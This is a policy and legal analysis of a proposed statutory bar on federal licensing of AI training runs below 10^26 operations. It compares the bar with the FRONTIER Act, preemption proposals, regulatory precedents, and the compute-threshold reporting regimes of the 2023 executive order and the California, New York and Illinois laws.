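Congress could forbid federal officials to require permission for training runs below a stated size. No published federal bill is known to contain such a bar, but several texts from 2026 limit what officials may do about AI and show how Congress might word a bar.

### The closest existing language

The closest provision to such a bar is section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act, which makes the bill's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The House text applies this limit to any action with the "purpose or effect of suspending, restricting, conditioning, or otherwise limiting" the model's development, deployment or internal use. A licence requirement imposed because of such a risk would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

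But section 8(l) protects only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The protection also depends on the official's reason for acting. An official who demanded a licence to prevent theft or to keep technology from China could argue that the ground was not imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines "imminent" loosely, and a broader reading would let the Commerce Secretary do more by emergency order while further limiting what the rest of the government can do by other means.

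If section 8(l) had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have cited it against the Commerce Department's letter. The company would have had to show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that officials acted substantially because of an imminent catastrophe rather than to control exports.

Other proposals would not create a licensing requirement, but they would not prohibit one either. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the Great American AI Act draft relies on private audits after training and gives no agency a veto. A later Congress or an inventive agency could still try to require pre-approval. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework has the same limitation. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it recommends no new federal regulator and asks Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led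 standards. That recommendation would not stop the Commerce Department from using the powers it already has.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would make it harder for the government to stop a model. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Unlike these provisions, which protect developers from orders against particular models, a bar on pre-approval would free them from having to ask for permission.

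### An illustrative clause

Nobody in Congress has proposed the following clause. It is an invented example, with some of its wording adapted from the FRONTIER Act.

- (a) No officer or agency of the United States, including the President, may require any person to obtain approval before training an AI model with 10^26 or fewer operations.
- (b) "Approval" includes a licence, permit or certification, a mandatory waiting period, and a condition on federal funding that has the same effect.
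- (c) The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- (d) This section does not affect duties to report, rules on release, use or export, lawful orders against a particular run, or liability for harm.
- (e) No other law authorises a requirement that this section forbids unless that law refers to this section.
- (f) A person subject to such a requirement may sue in federal court to have it set aside.

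The company planning the March run would get nothing from this clause, because its 3 × 10^26 operations are three times the limit.

Subsection (a) names the president because a bar on "agencies" might not cover him. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Naming him would also weaken any claim that he has inherent power to license training. Justice Jackson wrote in the steel seizure case that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress has so far enacted nothing about training licences, but a bar would put a president who demanded one in that position.

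The clause does not bind private companies, so a cloud provider could refuse to rent chips to a developer until it had seen the developer's safety plan. But an agency could not order developers to get a private auditor's consent before training, because subsection (a) covers approval from anyone.

The definition of approval should include waiting periods, because they delay a run even if the agency never objects. Funding conditions are harder to draft. The Energy Department owns supercomputers and has to choose who uses them, and a university could argue that (b), read literally, forbids this choice as a form of approval. Congress would need an exception for the government's own computers, and probably another for models the government is paying a company to build.

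The clause also has a serious gap, because it forbids approval requirements but not prohibitions. An agency with the authority to do so could ban a class of runs outright, with no way to apply for permission, and still comply with the clause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. A flat speed limit would not require developers to apply for anything, so the clause would not cover it. To protect small runs from such limits as well, Congress would have to add "or prohibit any person from" to subsection (a).

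The clause also would not cover an informal request. If an official asked a developer to postpone a run and hinted that its next release might otherwise face trouble, the official would have imposed no requirement that a court could set aside. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "purpose or effect" would cover more, but the developer would still have to prove what the official meant.

The bar covers only training, so the federal government could still require a permit for a data centre's gas turbines, even if the lack of one delayed a run. An agency might exploit this limit by asking for authority to license the ownership of large numbers of chips. It could also require permission before a model in reinforcement learning connects to the internet. A court would have to decide whether that requirement regulated training or use, and there is little in the wording of the bar to settle the question.

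Without subsection (e), the government could argue that the bar left intact its power to allocate facilities under the older Defense Production Act. Judges are reluctant to find that one statute has implicitly repealed part of another, and they try to give effect to both. Subsection (e) removes that argument, much as the FRONTIER Act does by providing that no other law "shall be construed as authorizing" a restriction covered by section 8(l).

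### Going to court

Suppose the clause is law and the Commerce Department issues a rule on 1 February requiring its approval for every run above 10^25 operations. A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^25 operations on 1 March would not have to break the rule and risk punishment to challenge it in court. Since *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), companies have been able to challenge a rule before it is enforced if it forces them to make an immediate and costly choice.

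The developer would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the rule while the case continues. It would have to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that an injunction was fair to both sides and in the public interest. The bar would make it easy to show that the developer would probably win. The dispute would be about whether the planned run was below 10^26, and the developer could support its claim with its model size, token count and chip-hours. Lost money usually does not count as irreparable harm, but many courts make an exception when the defendant is the government, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages.

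That exception helps the developer get its injunction, but it also means the developer could not recover the money it loses while waiting. A developer with 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each loses $4.8 million for each day they stand idle. Congress could add a right to compensation, or at least let a successful developer recover its legal fees, since the general fee statute excludes most companies worth more than $7 million.

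An injunction might protect only the developer that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside the case, but left open whether courts may cancel an unlawful rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. The words "set aside" in subsection (f) come from that Act and would support canceling the rule for everyone.

Subsection (f) would matter most if the government used export law, which Congress has largely exempted from the Administrative Procedure Act. Without the subsection's right to sue, a developer might have to argue that officials had acted entirely outside the law. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass because it rarely succeeds.

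### Why a later Congress could repeal it

The TikTok case shows that a statutory bar of this kind can restrain a president but doesn't stop Congress from passing a new law. When President Trump tried to use his emergency economic powers against TikTok in 2020, two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because a 1988 law barred presidents from using those powers on informational materials. In 2024 Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok, and the 1988 law didn't prevent this because it limited only the president's emergency powers.

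A bar on training licences would be equally vulnerable, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later Congress may override an earlier statute by implication, even if that statute demands an express reference. Subsection (e) would therefore influence how judges read an ambiguous later law, but a clear licensing statute would prevail without mentioning the bar.

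If the Ban Superintelligence Act passed, a bar on pre-approval below 10^26 would not stop the Act's secretary from setting the permit threshold at 10^25. Wilkins reports that the secretary would also get complete access to the labs' digital and physical infrastructure, and that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

In practice, the difficulty of passing legislation would protect the bar from repeal. A repeal bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The same requirements would also make the bar difficult to enact.

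### Three training runs

A developer's freedom under the clause would depend on the size of the run, whether the plan changes and what kind of model the run produces.

If a start-up used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose language model, at a cost of about $56 million in chip rental, the clause would protect the whole run. Officials could still use the Defense Production Act to ask for the company's test results, and the Commerce Department could require an export licence before the company gave foreign users the weights. If the finished model had advanced cyber capabilities, the government could invite the company to join its voluntary review, which has no compute minimum. Anyone the model injured could sue. But if the FRONTIER Act were also law, the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against the model, because it would not be a frontier model.

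A training run can outgrow its plan. For example, a developer might start on 1 March with 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, planning 6.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 8 × 10^25. Pre-training ends on 20 March, and the reinforcement learning should finish four days later. The model keeps improving, so the engineers extend the reinforcement learning. At the same utilisation, the total passes 10^26 on 30 March and reaches 1.2 × 10^26 on 5 April.

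The illustrative clause does not settle what happens on 30 March. On one reading, the run was never protected, because the model ended up taking more than 10^26 operations. A developer could then lose its protection retrospectively by deciding late to continue. Congress could instead protect any run that the developer honestly expected to stay below the limit, but developers would then have a reason to estimate low and extend their runs later.

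A better rule would protect only the first 10^26 operations. If another statute required a licence for larger runs, the developer would have to pause on 30 March, save the weights and apply. A 30-day review would cost $144 million in idle chips, slightly more than the run had cost so far. In practice, the developer would apply early or stop at, say, 9.5 × 10^25 operations. If no such statute existed, the developer could continue, because losing the protection would not itself require it to get a licence.

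But other duties would begin at the same point. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an emergency order on 31 March that would have been unlawful on 29 March, even though the model would be almost the same.

A non-profit laboratory that trains a biological model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion letters of DNA would use about 2.2 × 10^24 operations and spend about $3 million on chip rental. The model would be roughly the size of Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025. The training run would use a small fraction of the compute allowed under the bar's limit, but more than 20 times the 10^23 operations that President Biden's order set as the threshold for biological models. A bar with a single limit would therefore exempt models like this one from pre-approval, even though officials had set their lowest threshold for biological models.

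Subsection (a) covers any AI model. If Congress instead borrowed the FRONTIER Act's definition of a foundation model, which requires a broad data set and a wide range of tasks, the DNA model would probably lose the protection. The FRONTIER Act's duties would also not apply to it, whatever its size.

Officials could still control dangerous biological work by other means, such as the existing rules on who may possess certain pathogens. But although federal agencies already make some grant recipients review risky pathogen experiments before starting them, subsection (b) would probably forbid agencies from requiring the same review before a grant recipient trained a model on viral genomes.

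| Government action | 4 × 10^25 run | Run that passes 10^26 | DNA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licence to train | Forbidden | Possible above 10^26, if another statute requires it | Forbidden |
| Demand for test results | Lawful, given a link to defence | Lawful, given a link to defence | Lawful, given a link to defence |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order, if enacted | Unavailable | Available above 10^26 | Unavailable |
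| Rules on release | Lawful if Congress authorises them | Lawful if Congress authorises them | Lawful if Congress authorises them |
| Export licence for the weights | Lawful within export law | Lawful within export law | Lawful within export law |
| Lawsuits over harm | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| State licence to train | Lawful unless Congress preempts it | Lawful unless Congress preempts it | Lawful unless Congress preempts it |

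### Above the line

A statute that barred agencies from requiring licences for runs below 10^26 would not authorise them to require licences for larger runs, because an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. An agency might still argue that Congress must have assumed it could license the larger runs, since judges sometimes infer that a statute which mentions one thing deliberately leaves out another.

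A careful drafter would still add a sentence stating that the section does not authorise an approval requirement for runs at or above the threshold. The political effect would be harder to control, because once Congress had barred pre-approval for runs below 10^26 operations, requiring a licence for larger runs might seem a natural counterpart.

Agencies probably cannot require a licence for domestic training under existing law, so the bar would mostly forbid something they already lack the power to do. It would still make a lawsuit over a licence requirement quicker and its outcome more predictable. It would also stop agencies from using grants to impose a licence indirectly, and guide judges who later had to interpret a vaguely worded AI statute.

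The bar would not have changed the events of 2026, because subsection (d) does not affect controls on finished models. A company that feared a repeat would benefit more from deadlines and hearings for release decisions.

### What the states could still do

The clause binds only the federal government, so California could still require a licence for a run of 4 × 10^25 operations. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) suggests that a developer would lose if it argued that the state licence obstructed Congress's aim of keeping such runs free of pre-approval. In that case, the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards on motorboats, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that people could still sue under state law over boats without them. Congress would have to preempt state laws to stop states from requiring licences.

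Many federal proposals would override state AI laws. The White House asked Congress in March to preempt them, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Stan describes the Senate leaders' draft as overriding them too. The Great American AI Act draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, so a state training licence would be invalid, but a state rule about how people use a finished model could survive.

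The FRONTIER Act would preempt, with no expiry date, state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting that relate to catastrophic risk. The audit provision includes any requirement that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" training a model. This is the closest the bill comes to a general ban on pre-approval. The provision has no compute threshold, so it protects training runs of any size, but only from states and cities. States would keep their powers over child safety, their own purchases and the use of AI. They would also keep general laws that do not target AI developers, so a state could still refuse a data centre an ordinary building permit.

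Preemption replaces state law with federal law, while a moratorium pauses the states' authority and need not put any federal standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. LawAI criticises that moratorium for replacing state laws with essentially nothing. It would support a bill like the Great American AI Act if the bill had narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

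President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed officials to identify state AI laws to challenge. The order named only Colorado's law, but Axios' *AI+ Government* expected California's and New York's frontier laws to be among the first targets. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

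If Congress combined preemption of state laws with a federal bar on pre-approval, no government in the United States could require permission for a training run below the threshold. Public Citizen, a consumer group, already objects that the Great American AI Act would leave oversight to a federal government that has "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections". The objection would be stronger if Congress also barred federal officials from using one of the main forms of oversight. Supporters could answer that reporting duties, audits and liability would remain, but only if Congress enacted them or left the states' versions in place.

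### Earlier American laws of this kind

Congress has exempted whole classes of products from pre-approval before. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treats vitamins, herbs and similar products as a kind of food, so manufacturers may sell them without the Food and Drug Administration's approval. If the FDA thinks a supplement is dangerous, the agency has to prove it.

That can be slow, as it was with the herb ephedra. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997, after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but did not ban it until 2004. A manufacturer then sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2006. The FDA had some power throughout, and the law allows immediate action against an imminent hazard, but the agency had the burden of proof and the evidence came from people who had already taken the product.

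The 1994 law is also less absolute than the illustrative clause. A manufacturer that wants to use an ingredient not sold in the United States before October 1994 must generally send the FDA safety evidence 75 days before selling it, though the FDA need not reply. Congress could set a similar requirement for unusual training runs, such as the first to use a new method, but subsection (b) would have to allow the waiting period.

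The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the FDA's authority over medical devices, including hospital administration programs, fitness apps and some tools that advise doctors. The exemption for advice tools depends partly on whether a doctor can independently review the reasons for a recommendation, which is a much vaguer test than a number of operations. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption more narrowly than many developers had expected, and it relaxed parts of that interpretation in January 2026.

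The Cures Act lets the FDA regain authority over software in several of the exempt categories. The agency must first find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comments. A compute bar could include the same provision, which would let officials respond to new evidence without waiting for Congress.

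Both federal laws removed powers that the FDA had or plausibly claimed, so they had a larger immediate effect than a bar on training licences would.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, is closer in subject. It lets state and local governments restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, promotes a similar model law for other states.

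ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* has no compute threshold. It applies the same test to restrictions on a student's laptop and on a training run of 10^27 operations, and it counts permits as restrictions. A state that wanted to license training could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. But the model law defines a compelling interest as one that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means", and the state would struggle to show that inspections or security standards could not achieve the same aim. A simple reporting duty would probably pass, since it does not restrict what anyone does with a computer.

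The phrase "lawful purposes" weakens the protection. A state could make it a crime to train certain models and then argue that such training has no lawful purpose. A court would probably resist this argument, because accepting it would let a state avoid the protection by prohibiting the training, but the text does not rule it out.

Neither law would help against a federal licence. The model law covers only state and local bodies and disclaims any effect on federal law, and the Constitution would in any case prevent a state from overriding a valid federal licensing statute. A right-to-compute law and a federal bar would therefore complement each other. The state law has a strict test with exceptions, while the illustrative clause has a fixed number and almost no exceptions.

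### The case for a bar

Supporters can argue that a developer should know, before it rents a data centre, whether it will need permission. A statutory threshold would provide that certainty more cheaply than a lawsuit over the meaning of "allocate" in a 1950 law. The benefit is modest, because the developer would still face uncertainty over the release of its model.

The argument about small firms depends on where Congress sets the threshold. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has attacked the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. He predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*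 (2026) reports that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models. That ratio holds only for the very largest runs, as Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models showed.

Sacks was criticising safety duties, but his point applies more strongly to a licence, which can stop a small firm entirely. However, a firm that can spend nearly $140 million on a run just below 10^26 is not small. Barring pre-approval only below 10^25 would protect most start-ups without also protecting some of the most capable models in the world.

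Open research has a stronger claim to this protection. A licence applicant must be able to promise to control the model, and volunteers who train a model together and publish its weights can't do that. Academic researchers also train many small models to compare methods, so a wait before each run would hurt them more than it would hurt a company that trains one large model a year. Opponents of a bar usually reply that nobody wants to license such work. A supporter can answer that, if so, the bar wouldn't block any rule that anyone wants. A limit of 10^24 operations, or about $1.4 million in chip rental, would protect most university projects.

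A bar would be most useful if Congress also created a licence for larger runs, because it would then limit a power that officials actually had. Officials who run a licensing system tend to find reasons to extend it, and a statute might let them lower the threshold by regulation. A bar in the same statute would set a fixed floor, and officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold any further.

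### The case against

The main objection is that the threshold would stay fixed while developers learned to do more with each operation. LawAI warns that a threshold nobody updates can cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or do both. Officials can still ask for useful reports that an outdated reporting threshold misses, but an outdated bar would prevent them from requiring pre-approval for a run below the threshold, even if they knew it was dangerous.

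Supporters could answer by letting an agency adjust the threshold. But officials may only raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so a bar that used it could only expand to protect more runs. An expiry date would be simpler. If the bar lapsed after three years, as the Great American AI Act's preemption would, Congress would have to look at the evidence again before renewing it.

The other objection is that the bar could keep officials from responding adequately to an emergency. Suppose that in 2028 someone publishes a training method that lets a run of 10^24 operations produce a model capable of shutting down hospitals' computer systems. For a few months, while hospitals repaired their software, officials might want to check every run that used the method. Orders against particular runs would not be enough, because officials would have to find each run first, and the bar would forbid them to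 make developers report their runs and wait for approval.

A supporter could reply that agencies have no such power today, so the bar would take nothing away, and that Congress can act fast in a crisis, as when it passed a $2 trillion relief law within weeks of the first Covid-19 lockdowns in 2020. But Congress took almost four years to replace the TikTok restrictions that judges had blocked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft. In a post quoted in Hashim's article, he wrote that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting frontier models. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since conceded that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

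Congress could meet much of this objection with an exception modelled on the Cures Act. The Commerce Secretary could require approval for a defined class of smaller runs after publishing evidence that they were likely to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The requirement would expire after, say, 180 days unless Congress extended it, and developers could challenge the evidence in court. In urgent cases the Secretary would need to act before the comment period, as the FRONTIER Act allows for provisional orders. Developers would lose some certainty, but a university training an ordinary model would have little reason to worry about the exception.

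## Reporting by compute in the United States: the 2023 executive order and the state laws

A bar on pre-approval like the one above would not affect reporting duties. So far, American governments have attached only reporting and disclosure duties to the size of a domestic training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order was the first to impose them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold in state law.

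### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 instructed the Secretary of Commerce, so it did not bind any company directly. It gave the Secretary 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act to require information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The order used that term for broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.

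Nobody can apply such a definition with confidence before a model exists, so the order supplied three numerical tests for the Secretary to use until the department wrote its own:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with its machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

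The networking condition in the third test distinguished clusters that can train a single model from buildings full of loosely connected servers. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links leave them idle.

The speed threshold was harder to apply because the order did not specify which of a chip's speed figures to use. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but only half as many in 8-bit. Nvidia's highest advertised figure doubles the speed again by assuming "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. The example company's 100,000 chips would have been 1% below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and far above it by the other two measures.

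A developer above either model threshold had to tell the federal government about its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. Finally, it had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and any steps it had taken in response. Until the government published testing guidance, these results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. Owners of large clusters had to report their existence, location and total computing power, which could have helped officials notice a company that had the chips for a large run but had not reported one.

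Section 4.2 of the executive order did not require companies to get approval for training runs, and it gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to refuse a run, delay it or attach conditions. A company that truthfully reported weak security had met its duty to report, and officials would have needed some other legal authority to make it improve its security.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed replacing the survey with a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, companies would have emailed the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a notice listing the large training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months.

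BIS would then have sent questions covering the order's three subjects and anything else relevant to safety or national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. After its last large run, it would have had to confirm each quarter for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

The proposal cleared up some of the order's ambiguities by excluding sparsity from the cluster calculation and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the standard formula for training compute does. It also raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided the cluster report by splitting its chips between two sites joined by fast links. The department left biological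 models to a separate survey.

Its definition of training included fine-tuning, which the order had not clearly covered. But the duty applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold.

The quarterly deadlines left another gap, because the rule had no waiting period and a company could have started a run before giving notice. If a company decided on 20 January to start a run on 1 March, its first notice would not have been due until 15 April. With 100,000 H100s, the run would have passed 10^26 operations two weeks before that deadline.

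### Objections

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Compute is a rough guide to danger, and developers' progress since 2024 has made it rougher. But if a reporting rule covers a harmless model, the developer only has to do some paperwork. The department also planned to update the thresholds as the technology changed.

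The paperwork would have been modest. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The estimate could have been too low, because the rule did not limit how many questions BIS could ask.

Secrecy was a more serious concern. The answers would have put several competitors' training plans and security measures in one government office, an obvious target for spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Although the Defense Production Act generally requires the government to keep such information confidential, it could still be stolen.

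A company could also have objected that a permanent register of civilian AI projects looks more like regulation than the industry studies the act allows. BIS answered by tying each question to military suppliers. It argued, for instance, that a supplier cannot safely build a model into a weapon without knowing whether the model is reliable. This argument works well for questions about reliability and theft, but less well for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make a pathogen. BIS justified those tests as preparing the defence industry for attacks by others. The department would still have had a reasonable chance of winning in court.

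### What the government actually received

The quarterly reporting system never began, so no court had to rule on it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal that November. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a general cancellation of Biden's policies.

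The January 2024 survey is therefore the only reporting under section 4.2(a) that the proposed rule mentions. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how useful they were. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Grok-3, the first publicly known model above the threshold, came out a few weeks after the order was revoked. xAI must have planned the model while the order was in force, and probably did much of the training then, but no public record shows whether it told the government.

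This history is weak evidence about whether reporting by compute works. The government collected one round of answers when almost no model reached the compute threshold, and stopped just as developers began to cross it.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law keeps the executive order's threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" but has no separate threshold for biological models and none for computing clusters. It covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so a model trained only on DNA would probably fall outside it at any size.

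The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) divides developers into two groups. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering topics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

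A "large" developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. In its release reports, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

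A developer writes its own framework and must follow it, but California sets no safety standard that a model must meet. If the framework promises that no large run will begin until certain security measures are in place, the state can penalise the company for starting without them. It can't impose that penalty on a company that made no such promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

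Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities. These staff might reveal a problem during training that the company had no duty to report.

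The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's network would usually not count unless it caused catastrophic harm or deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore not require developers to report most of the known break-ins of 2026.

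### One run under the order and under SB 53

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue decides in December to train its first frontier model, using 2 × 10^26 operations. The run uses 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, lasts from 1 March to 28 April, and costs about $281 million in chip rental. The company uses the model internally before releasing it on 1 July. The middle column assumes that the order is still in force and the Commerce Department has adopted its proposed rule.

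| Date | 2023 order with the proposed rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Company tells BIS about the planned run | Nothing due |
| 24 February | Answers due, if BIS sent questions on 25 January | Nothing due |
| 1 March: run starts | No reply from BIS needed | Safety framework must be public |
| 15 April | Second notice, with answers to new questions due in late May | Nothing due |
| About 1 June | Nothing due | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment goes to the state |
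| 1 July: release | Nothing due | Public report on the model and its risk assessments |
| 15 July | Third notice, with answers about later tests due in August | Nothing due |

Under the order, federal officials would have known about the run six weeks before it started, and they would have known how the company planned to protect the weights early enough to suggest improvements. California learns nothing about this run before training, because SB 53 does not require a developer to announce a run or disclose its size. The state may first hear about the model in June, after training is over.

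SB 53 gives the public far more information than the executive order did. The public can read the framework in March and the risk summaries in July, though the company may redact trade secrets and security details. The order did not provide for any public report, and officials might not have received test results completed in June until August, after the release.

If a thief copied the weights on 10 April and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require a report. The proposed federal rule had no deadline for reporting thefts, but BIS would probably have learned of this one from the company's answers in May about who possessed the weights.

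The company could start on 1 March under both systems. If it kept the finished model for its own use, SB 53 would never require a release report, whereas the order's duties did not depend on release.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The original version went further than California's law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises that version as prohibiting deployments that posed risks of critical harm, which would have restricted release but not training.

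Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the act's whole text with one much closer to SB 53. The final version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits the ban on dangerous releases, the clause on distilled models and the $100 million test for training costs. Without the last two, its definition of a frontier model matches California's almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

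New York is stricter than California about reporting incidents. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules requiring more information. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research.

Section 1428 is the closest thing to a licence in the act. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

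The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same mechanism and requires the same kind of company details. Both are registration requirements. New York's office has no stated power to reject a complete statement because it objects to the company's plans. It can decide what information the form must contain, so it could perhaps ask about planned runs, but the text does not give it authority to turn the form into an application for approval. A company that trains only in Texas would not need to file for the training, but it would have to file before offering the model in New York. If it already sold another frontier model there, it should have filed by then.

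### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its main novelty, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The disclosure statement and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

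Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and examines its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own security promises, but would have no power to stop a training run.

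That version also leaves out California's reference to the compute a developer "intends to use", so it has the same gap as the House draft for a company's first frontier run.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
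| Heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Filing needed to develop a model | None | Disclosure statement, for large developers | Disclosure statement, for large developers |
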